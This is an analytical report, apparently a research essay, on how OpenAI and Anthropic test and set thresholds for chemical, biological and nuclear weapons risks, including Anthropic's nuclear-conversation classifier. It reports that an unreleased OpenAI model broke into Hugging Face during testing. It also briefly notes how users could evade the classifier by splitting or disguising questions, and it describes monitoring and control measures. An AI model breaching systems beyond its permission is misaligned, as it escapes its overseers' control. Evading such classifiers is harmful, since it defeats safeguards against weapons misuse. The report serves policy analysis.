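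The other decisions OpenAI made in 2025 only partly support this suspicion. It removed persuasion because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and argued that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. So having tests for a risk was not enough to keep it on the list. AI self-improvement stayed on the list, although that field had nothing like biosecurity's long-established community of experts. But OpenAI could study self-improvement in-house by comparing a model's work with that of its researchers.

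This suggests that the criterion favours risks a company can test by itself or with consultants it can hire. Companies can't test nuclear risks this way because governments hold the relevant knowledge. Nuclear risks could still meet the criterion in future, since Anthropic has done some nuclear work in partnership with the US nuclear security agency.

Tractability may explain much of what OpenAI did about nuclear weapons, but it explains little of the gap between chemistry and biology. Researchers can test chemical risks with harmless substitute tasks, and Amazon included chemical attacks in its planning trial. OpenAI could probably have commissioned a chemical test if it had wanted one.

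A danger could also stay on the research list permanently. Dangers on that list get no threshold and less routine testing, so their tests remain immature, which keeps them on the list. OpenAI tried to guard against this by promising to develop tests for its research categories and to review them periodically. In May 2026, thirteen months later, OpenAI gave the same reasons for treating nuclear weapons separately, in almost the same words, and said it would continue to research the threat. Nothing public had changed, though OpenAI may have made progress that it could not publish because of the secrecy it had described.

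### The case for a short list, and how people reacted

OpenAI has defended short lists of tracked risks since 2023, when it wrote that it wanted to "go deep" on a few categories and test for the worst cases in each. It described its original list as the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. In 2025 it added that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also said it had set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

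This is a good argument for giving the worst risks their own rules, because a company that had to run every possible test before every release might run most of them badly. It is a weaker argument for the nuclear decision, because a danger as severe as nuclear war or nuclear terrorism deserves a good deal of attention by OpenAI's own standard of proportion. The difficulty of measuring that danger is a reason to spend more on research as well as to delay a threshold.

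Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the new framework. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily and for making the risk categories clearer, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. Those who welcomed the clearer categories accepted, at least implicitly, a list without nuclear weapons, but this falls well short of a considered defence of the change.

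Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk. His first example was persuasion. He acknowledged that some of his complaints also applied to other AI companies.

The actions of others in the field are probably better evidence that they could accept OpenAI's change on nuclear weapons. The WMDP team had left nuclear weapons out of its benchmark in 2024, a year before OpenAI's change. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in 2026. Neither decision proves OpenAI was right, but OpenAI was not alone in thinking a company could publish a serious weapons policy without a nuclear threshold.

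### The 2026 framework and the laws behind it

New laws then required OpenAI to consider risks more broadly. On 28 May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that went beyond what the law required.

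The new document covers all four types of CBRN weapons. OpenAI defines the risk as enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, develop, acquire, release or use such weapons, or by greatly increasing the damage they could do. The document also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed the year before.

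The threshold for harm is also much lower than the thousands of victims in the 2025 definition. OpenAI counts a risk if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would qualify. On paper, this removes much of the doubt about whether chemical weapons are severe enough to track.

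OpenAI's priorities stayed much the same, however. In the same framework, OpenAI says that its safeguards are mainly against biological and chemical threats, and that it still tests biology first because its potential severity is greater. It sorts models into three CBRN tiers, the second of which covers help for novices with known biological or chemical threats. The third closely follows the 2025 Critical threshold, and its part about automation likewise mentions only biological threats. No tier has a specific nuclear or radiological test. The laws changed what OpenAI had to address in writing, but they do not seem to have led it to adopt new chemical or nuclear thresholds.

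OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered the framework out of date. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI also suspected that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra*.

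The reasons for the rewrite had little to do with chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring models, securing the company's research computers and keeping models under human control. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It committed these resources within weeks because of a break-in and a measurement showing that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI had seen neither with chemical or nuclear misuse, and without its own tests for those risks, it was unlikely to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

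In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its training safeguards, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI posted no new Preparedness Framework on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November, and the GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November still uses the three tracked categories of April 2025.

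## Chemical weapons tests at AI companies and the 2026 call for more

In May 2025, a month after OpenAI explained why it would test biology first, Anthropic described a similar choice. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models, says that the company ran no specific chemical tests of its own because it was prioritizing biological risks. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models.

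Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a trial in which ten chemists worked on plans for chemical attacks, seven of them with help from a model. Between the two reports, in February 2026, two weapons specialists had complained publicly that AI companies were neglecting chemical attacks.

### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Anthropic's tables for Opus 4 list nine kinds of biological test, and its results include a tenth, on the screening of DNA orders. The tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon. But the threshold Anthropic was checking covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

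Anthropic was able to publish detailed results from the planning trial in biology. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis had suggested that the risk would stay acceptable up to 2.8 times and become significantly worse at five times. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it switched them on as a precaution.

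Anthropic published no such figure for chemistry, so readers could not tell from its published results whether a model doubled a chemical attacker's chances or made no difference.

Anthropic wrote that it focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It did not claim that chemical tests were too difficult to run. If the company's stated reasons are its real ones, this supports scale of harm over tractability as the explanation.

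### Chemical testing by governments

Leaving chemical tests to governments had some advantages. Governments run laboratories that study defences against chemical weapons, and their specialists can use secret information that a company's staff may not see.

The public, however, learned almost nothing, because Anthropic did not report which chemical tests the two institutes had run, how Opus 4 had done or what the institutes had concluded. It said some of its CBRN thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, though it shared its full assessment with the outside partners who tested the model. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of where a model gives good answers about weapons could help an attacker. But Anthropic published overall scores for biology, and it is hard to see why an overall score for chemistry would be more dangerous.

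Governments continued to test Anthropic's models in 2026. In April, Anthropic wrote that it had given Claude Mythos Preview to outside groups, some of them government organisations, for testing in several areas, including CBRN. It used their results in its risk assessment but reported none of them in the section on chemical risk.

Published reports therefore probably understate how much chemical testing takes place, and the gap between biological and chemical testing may be smaller than it appears. Outsiders can't tell how much smaller, or whether Anthropic followed the institutes' advice.

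### Hersman and Nelson's argument for separate tests

Rebecca Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. Their criticism of the focus on pandemics therefore did not come only from chemical weapons specialists who wanted more attention for their own field.

Hersman and Nelson think companies are right to worry about pandemics. But they want separate tests for chemical weapons such as sarin, because the technical steps differ, and for improvised explosives, which companies had also promised at a summit in Seoul to address. They also think the focus on lone attackers has left threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined.

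The 2026 call for more chemical weapons tests criticizes some companies for publishing tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without explaining whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack. It names no companies, but Anthropic's report on Opus 4 fits the description, and so does OpenAI's use of biological tests as indicators of chemical risk. Even if a company publishes no chemical test, a government may have tested its models.

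Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that a company watching only for pandemic threats would miss the warning sign. They give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo went in the opposite order, from biological weapons to chemical ones. But Aum shows that one group may pursue both, so even a company that cared only about pandemics would have a reason to watch for chemical misuse. This may be their best argument, because it doesn't depend on how many people a chemical attack could kill.

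The proposed remedy is a set of partnerships between governments and companies, in which people with security clearances from both sides would combine secret intelligence with companies' data about suspicious users. This would probably help more with catching attackers than with testing models, because a company can learn something about a model's chemical abilities by hiring a few chemists.

### Mauroni's reply

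Al Mauroni, who writes about weapons of mass destruction policy, discussed their article alongside one by Junaid Nabi, a scientist at RAND's school of public policy. Nabi had complained that US policy treats deliberate biological attacks and natural pandemics as one problem. Mauroni found both articles interesting but impractical, and did not think the partnerships would ever happen. He thought the articles had skipped the earlier question of whether anyone was likely to make such weapons with AI at all.

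He imagines an angry loner with a high school education who uses an AI model without safeguards. The model supplies technical information and finds equipment. The loner would still have to handle extremely toxic material safely, put it in a device, take it to a public event and release it, all without telling anyone who might alert the police. He thinks states have less need for AI because existing biological agents would serve them well enough. He would rather have intelligence agencies find and stop particular groups than have officials write rules for AI companies. He also thinks better laboratory security would be a smarter investment.

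Most of his detailed argument is about biology, and only some of it applies to chemistry. A chemical attacker does not need to find the right strain of an organism. Spreading the weapon is a problem for both chemical and biological attackers, but Aum's record suggests that spreading sarin poorly reduces deaths without preventing an attack.

Mauroni's argument also does not support companies that test biology first. He asks how much the US government should spend on a remote chance of terrorism when a future pandemic is much more probable and could affect tens of millions of people. If he is right, companies should also worry less about AI-enabled biological attacks. That would close the gap between biology and chemistry by reducing attention to biology, whereas Hersman and Nelson want to close it by increasing attention to chemistry.

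Part of this disagreement is about what untrained people can do with a model. The 2025 laboratory trial in biology partly supports Mauroni, since beginners with AI did little better than those without it. Anthropic's 2026 chemical trial used people with doctorates, so it doesn't show whether he is right about loners.

### Two chemical weapons experts in April 2026

Eight weeks after Hersman and Nelson's article, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that two experts in defence against chemical weapons had red-teamed the model, that is, tried to get dangerous help from it.

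The order of events is not evidence that the article led to the tests. Anthropic could already have been preparing them, and its models had improved a great deal since Opus 4. It had also adopted a new version of its safety policy, and the weapons thresholds it now applied were specific to chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic reported the result in one sentence, saying that the two experts' findings mirrored those of its biology red-teamers. More than a dozen experts had tested the model in biology, rating its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The biology experts found the model quick and well read, but overconfident and seldom original.

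The experts were looking for very large attacks. In biology, this meant events much worse than COVID-19, and in chemistry, events worse than any known terrorist attack, which Anthropic defined as more than 3,000 casualties. Anthropic probably meant deaths, because some counts of the injured in the Tokyo subway attack already exceed 3,000. A model that could help someone repeat the Tokyo attack, but nothing larger, might have raised little concern. Hersman and Nelson had asked for tests of more probable attacks as well as the most extreme ones, so this exercise met only part of their request.

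Anthropic's method of combining the ratings also gave chemistry little weight. The company would treat the ratings as a meaningful sign that a model might have crossed its higher threshold if at least a third of all the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top score of 4. There were only two chemical experts, so a model with outstanding ability only in chemistry could not have met that rule, though Anthropic would presumably have investigated if both had given it a 4.

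Anthropic also monitored for chemical misuse and used classifiers to block high-priority chemical weapons content that has no ordinary use.

### The June 2026 trial with ten chemists

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. They are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Their system card has a separate section of chemical results, based on two exercises.

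In the red teaming, chemical experts rated the model's help at or near specialist level and occasionally close to the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic noted that this was higher than the median rating in biology.

The other exercise was an uplift trial. Ten people with doctorates in chemistry worked separately on plans involving a novel chemical agent. Seven had a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the plans on the same scale as in a biological trial. Anthropic described the participants as non-experts, apparently because they were not weapons specialists. Those with the model mostly received moderate help and felt it made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic also reported "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but published no scores or margins of error.

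The plans were plausible on paper, but the model could not establish that they would work physically. It also could not solve the problems of producing and using an agent on a large scale, which Aum had faced with sarin. Its instructions for larger quantities were so general that only trained chemists could have followed them.

The testers also found that the model made arithmetic errors, gave different estimates when asked again, and proposed overly optimistic plans. It stated invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate them to know which to trust. It rarely suggested anything not already published.

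A user with more expertise got more out of the model. There were hints of the same pattern in OpenAI's 2024 biology study. If the pattern holds in chemistry, the model would be more useful to someone like Aum's chemist than to the loner in Mauroni's example. Aum's chemist managed without AI, though, so help for experts matters most if it lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. One example is producing larger quantities, which the model was weak at helping with.

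The higher ratings in chemistry are a reason to question OpenAI's assumption that models will become dangerous in biology first. But they don't show that Mythos 5 was better at chemistry than at biology. Different experts rated each field, and some may have graded more generously than others. The chemical task may also have been easier. If Anthropic used the same targets as in April, the chemists had to plan for several thousand casualties, while the biologists had to plan for something worse than COVID-19.

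### What so small a trial cannot show

With only three people in the comparison group, luck can have a large effect. Suppose that half of all chemists with doctorates could write a good plan using only the internet. The chance that three chemists chosen at random would all fail is:

½ × ½ × ½ = 1 in 8

In that case the model would look far more useful than it was. Luck could also hide a real benefit if the three happened to be unusually good.

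A trial of this size can produce convincing evidence, but only if the two groups' scores barely overlap. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so if the model made no difference, the three people without it would get the three lowest scores by chance only about 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that the best of the three scored higher than just two of the seven people with the model. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in four of the 120 cases. Counting equally large gaps in the opposite direction doubles that to eight in 120, or 6.7%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, so this result would not be statistically significant. Tied scores, which are likely on a short scale, would complicate the calculation. Anthropic did not publish the individual scores, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these scenarios is closer to what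 happened.

Even a clean separation would give only a rough idea of how much the model helped.

The chemists also wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so their moderate uplift might shrink in practice, as the 2025 trial suggests it does in biology. But it might shrink less in chemistry, since Aum's history suggests a trained chemist can learn more from written instructions than a biologist can. Only a practical test with harmless chemicals could settle this.

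The chemical trial is also hard to compare with the biological one in the same system card. The biological trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no internet-only group for that trial. The chemical trial was smaller but had such a group, which is an important advantage in its design.

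Amazon's planning trial did not confirm sizeable uplift for chemical attacks. It used different models and participants, so it does not contradict Anthropic's result, but it is another reason not to rely on a single group of ten chemists.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

In July, Anthropic again gave chemical risk its own section in the system card for Claude Opus 5. In September, it combined the chemical and biological results of its human testing for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

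Three chemical experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3 because they thought it was as helpful as Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The median rating was 3 and the average was 2, while the median in biology was 2. Whether the model seemed more helpful in chemistry than in biology therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the average of the three chemistry ratings. Anthropic concluded that the findings were comparable to those for Mythos 5, and noted that no expert had yet given any model the top rating.

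Anthropic's description of the tests for 5.1 does not include a new chemical trial or a new version of the biological one. The company says it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier, and it judged 5.1 only modestly more capable than its predecessors. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it also means Anthropic had to rely for longer on the June result from ten chemists.

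One finding from September was that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This feedback covered the whole exercise and wasn't measured separately for chemistry, but it suggests that a beginner like Mauroni's loner would have trouble using such a model safely or successfully.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed it. He described such judgements as ultimately a matter of "vibes". His objection applies more strongly to chemistry, where Anthropic had two or three experts' ratings and no automated scores.

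Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards also tend to leave out chemistry. When it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic (2026) said that one set of new classifiers responded to biology and chemistry, but its summary mentioned only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply for fuller access through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The biological safeguards may well cover dangerous chemistry too, so these omissions are weaker evidence of neglect than a missing test would be.

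### How far chemistry had caught up

The table compares the tests that Anthropic described in four of its system cards.

| System card | Chemical tests | Biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | None in-house | Ten kinds of test, including an uplift trial |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Red teaming by two experts | Red teaming by more than a dozen experts, two uplift trials, four kinds of automated test |
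| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Red teaming, uplift trial with ten chemists | Red teaming by two panels, uplift trial with 15 people, a planning exercise on crop disease, five kinds of automated test |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Red teaming by three experts | Red teaming, another exercise on crop disease, five kinds of automated test |

Chemistry got more attention in 2026 than in 2025, but none of the automated tests was chemical. This matters because a company can easily rerun an automated test on every new model, whereas red teaming takes up experts' time. SecureBio helped to develop several of the biological tests, and a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, worked with Anthropic on two others. Anthropic named no similar partner for chemistry. That fits the explanation from expert communities, since chemistry apparently lacked the kind of organisations that were ready to supply tests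 for biology.

The June trial also weakens the tractability explanation. Anthropic needed only ten chemists, some outside graders and a scale it already used for biology. It had run a similar planning trial in biology by May 2025, so it could probably have run a chemical one then too. Its biology work made the chemical trial easier to design, but Anthropic did not have to overcome a technical obstacle first.

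A chemical result would still have had little effect on Anthropic's decisions. By June the company was already treating its strongest models as meeting its threshold for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, so another worrying result would not have changed their status. Almost no chemical weapon could meet the higher threshold, for novel weapons, because its benchmark was COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to this higher threshold among the company's policy changes, but the July version of the policy kept the COVID-19 benchmark.

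Many chemical attacks would meet OpenAI's 2026 definition of harm, but the company had published few chemical tests. To do what Hersman and Nelson asked, a company would need both chemical tests and a threshold that a chemical attack could realistically meet.

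## The nuclear weapons filter built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

Anthropic did not test its models for nuclear risks itself in 2025 either, but it had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. NNSA staff tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones.

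Nuclear weapons come last in most counts of published tests and policies, but those counts leave out secret work. Anthropic's partnership with the US nuclear security agency is the best public evidence of how much they might leave out.

### A year of testing in secret

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) first made the tests public. By then, NNSA staff were red-teaming Claude in a top secret environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 dates the formal partnership to February 2024, while Axios and Anthropic's later announcement give April. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April.

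Wendin Smith, a senior counterterrorism official at the NNSA, told Axios that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce answers that pose nuclear or radiological risks. A month earlier, President Biden had issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out classified testing. The NNSA therefore had both the experts and a presidential instruction to test AI, while the OPCW had chemical experts but no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

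To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance from its tests, and Anthropic publishes none of them. As a result, Anthropic does not know exactly which questions its model answered well, and people outside both organizations know even less.

### How they built and checked the classifier

After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. They turned the list into a classifier, which Anthropic compares to an e-mail spam filter.

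The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples that the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the resulting labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

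In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic then began using it experimentally to monitor a percentage of real conversations. The announcement describes monitoring and does not mention blocking answers, so the word "filter" slightly overstates the classifier's role.

### Why 96% accuracy is hard to interpret

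Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it depends on how many of the test conversations are harmful. Anthropic did not publish that number, but it follows from the others. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and these errors made up 3.8% of all the prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038

*h* = 0.73

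In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless, so a program that labelled every prompt harmful would have been right 73% of the time.

In real use, by contrast, hardly any conversations are attempts to build a bomb. As a made-up example, suppose that a million people talk to a chatbot and 100 of them want help with a nuclear weapon. The table shows the results if a classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged different shares of the harmless ones.

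| Share of harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 36,996 | 0.3% | 96.3% |
| None, because the program flags nothing | 0 | 0 | No flags | 99.99% |

A program that never flags anything is more accurate than a classifier that catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It is more important to measure how many harmful conversations the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it flags. When harm is this rare, a small change in the percentage of harmless conversations flagged greatly changes how many conversations people have to review.

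Anthropic's test was too small to measure precisely how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless conversations. The classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, but there were only about 80 of them. Even if it wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. The result is therefore consistent with a rate of zero, but also with a rate at which more than 99% of the flags in the example would be wrong. Anthropic went too far when it took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

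When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context. This is a sensible design, and it means an imprecise classifier can still be useful as the first of several checks.

The 94.8% detection rate came from invented conversations that Anthropic acknowledged were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real ones often fall in between. Someone trying to avoid detection could also spread questions over many conversations or disguise them as coursework. In one unplanned check, the classifier caught worrying prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But this was also a fairly easy test, because the red-teamers meant the prompts to be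 worrying.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used the invented prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If some of the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would be too flattering. (Axios had at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flagged, and later corrected this. The two kinds of error are easy to mix up, even for reporters who cover AI.)

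### Secrecy law and outside researchers

A sceptical researcher could not simply repeat the test with better prompts. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the government has declassified it. The rule can apply even to someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

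*AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives the best-known example. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Three years later the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that relied on unclassified sources. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on how far the law can restrict private citizens.

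The same could happen to someone who tests a chatbot. If the model combined public facts into a good design, the tester might have a secret document on their computer that they had no right to show anyone. The tester would probably not recognize a bad design, because the people who could grade it have security clearances. A cleared expert who publicly confirmed that an answer was right would reveal a secret. The law therefore makes it hard to write the questions, grade the answers or publish the results.

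Biologists face looser restrictions. Journals publish a great deal about dangerous viruses, so outside groups can write tests from that literature. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons written by Deloitte staff. People with general science degrees, degrees in the field and doctorates in the field had also answered the questions, so Anthropic could compare the model with each group. The model did better than the experts on 17 questions, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold of concern. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science also helped write longer tasks in which a model had to plan several stages of work with a virus.

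Anthropic also kept some of its biological results private, so the difference is partly one of degree. But biologists mostly decide for themselves what is too dangerous to publish, and they can choose to release an overall score. The NNSA already gives Anthropic high-level metrics that are safe to share with a private company. It might be able to give the public something similarly vague, such as whether Claude's answers had become more useful from one model to the next, but it has not.

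The NNSA partnership covers both nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic mentioned only nuclear weapons when it announced the classifier. The classifier apparently does not cover radiological risks, which are less secret and easier for outsiders to study, as Amazon did in its planning trial.

### The fissile material barrier

Even a perfect bomb design is useless without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are fissile, meaning they can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and increasing that share takes a large, specialised industrial plant. Plutonium comes from reactors and has to be separated from intensely radioactive used fuel. Governments guard these materials, and in most countries international inspectors check that civilian stocks have not gone missing. Police have caught smugglers with small amounts,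 but there is no public evidence that anyone outside a government has ever had enough for a bomb.

If a student like Phillips could design a bomb in 1976 using a library, lack of a design was probably not what stopped terrorists from building one over the next 50 years. But nobody built or tested his design, so it is weaker evidence than it seems, much like the molecules in the 2022 nerve agent experiment.

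Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough nuclear material for a bomb, and a 1 in 4 chance of then making one that works. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 40,000. If a chatbot raised the second chance to 1 in 2, the overall chance would double but still be tiny, at 1 in 20,000. Improving the guards at one badly protected store might well do more good than any chatbot safeguard. But if the bomb killed 100,000 people, the chatbot's help would raise the expected deaths per group from two and a half to five. That increase is not obviously smaller than the expected deaths AI adds through small chemical attacks. The difficulty of getting material is therefore a good reason to rank nuclear help below biological help, but a weaker reason to drop it from the list.

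The barrier also protects much less against governments. A state that already has uranium plants or reactors may instead lack engineers, and a model might help with that. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. That threshold matched the most realistic nuclear danger better than the usual picture of a lone terrorist did.

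### Whether the models had the ability in the first place

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, objected that the project assumes models have abilities they have not shown. No public evidence contradicts her, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has released a result in which Claude gave someone meaningful help towards a bomb. Models learn mostly from public text, which should contain few nuclear secrets, and they can't repeat secrets they have never seen. A model might work one out, as Phillips did, but that is still a guess.

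Anthropic argues that as models become more capable, people need to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. Princeton CITP quotes an earlier statement, from October 2024, in which the company wrote that it was "substantially closer" to real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains than a year before. That statement did not separate nuclear weapons from the other CBRN categories, and most of the public evidence behind it concerned biology.

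Khlaaf's objection is weaker because the classifier seems to have been neither expensive nor intrusive, since it covered part of the traffic and its errors mostly led to further review. Building a cheap safeguard before the danger is proven is reasonable, and companies did the same in biology. But her criticism does matter for what people conclude from the project, because a government agency's involvement can make a danger seem established when the public knows only that someone looked for it.

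### How nuclear weapons left Anthropic's policy

Six months after announcing the classifier, Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, but none for nuclear or radiological ones. In a later Risk Report, Anthropic accordingly refers to "CB weapons".

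Anthropic did not explain the omission. In the policy's changelog, it calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a blog post. There, Anthropic (2026) discusses ambiguous test results, slow governments and the limits of what one company can do alone, none of which is specific to nuclear weapons. Two remarks come closer to a reason. In the policy, Anthropic writes that it wants to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" instead of covering every legal obligation. In the post, it describes the safeguards it switched on in 2025 as primarily about chemical and biological weapons, although the threshold that triggered them covered all four kinds. On that reading, the company was mostly bringing its policy into line with what it already did.

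The new policy could still, in principle, cover nuclear weapons indirectly. Another threshold applies to models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-level research teams, and Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields it has in mind. But for now the company tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess" than other fields. This is unusually direct support for the tractability explanation, because Anthropic itself gives ease of testing as a reason for its choice.

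Anthropic continued to cover nuclear weapons in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced shortly before California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Anthropic uses it to meet legal requirements and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy for what it believes best practice should be. OpenAI similarly had two frameworks. One put nuclear weapons on its research list, and the other, written to comply with the law, included them under CBRN. Because of the law, both companies still covered nuclear weapons in writing after their own priorities had moved elsewhere.

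Anthropic's advice to lawmakers narrowed as well. In 2025 it proposed a federal law under which companies would publish how they handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four catastrophic risks in its 2026 proposal: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates its own development. The list includes neither chemical nor nuclear weapons.

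### Neglect, or work done out of sight

There is good evidence of unpublished work on nuclear risk. NNSA staff spent at least a year testing Claude, the Energy Department's national laboratories helped with the classifier, and the White House had asked for classified tests. Government bodies were also among the outside testers of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A count of published tests for nuclear risk would miss all of this. The total effort could be larger than that on chemical weapons, but outsiders cannot check.

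The testing may have been hidden, but secrecy can't explain the policy change, which was a real drop in priority. Anthropic had published a CBRN threshold for years without revealing anything about bomb design, and it could have kept one and left the testing to the NNSA. A threshold is a public promise to act if a model becomes dangerous enough, and Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer includes that promise for nuclear weapons.

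The nuclear case also only partly fits the explanation from expert communities. Nuclear specialists had a formal partnership with one of the leading AI developers by early 2024, before most of the biological tests that Anthropic later relied on were in use. But they worked for a government agency and couldn't publish, so other people couldn't build on their findings. The NNSA's red teaming produced one list of indicators for one company, whereas multiple companies use SecureBio's virology test and researchers debate it in public.

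Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. It is unclear how many did. The list behind the method would be harder to share, because the NNSA would have to agree.

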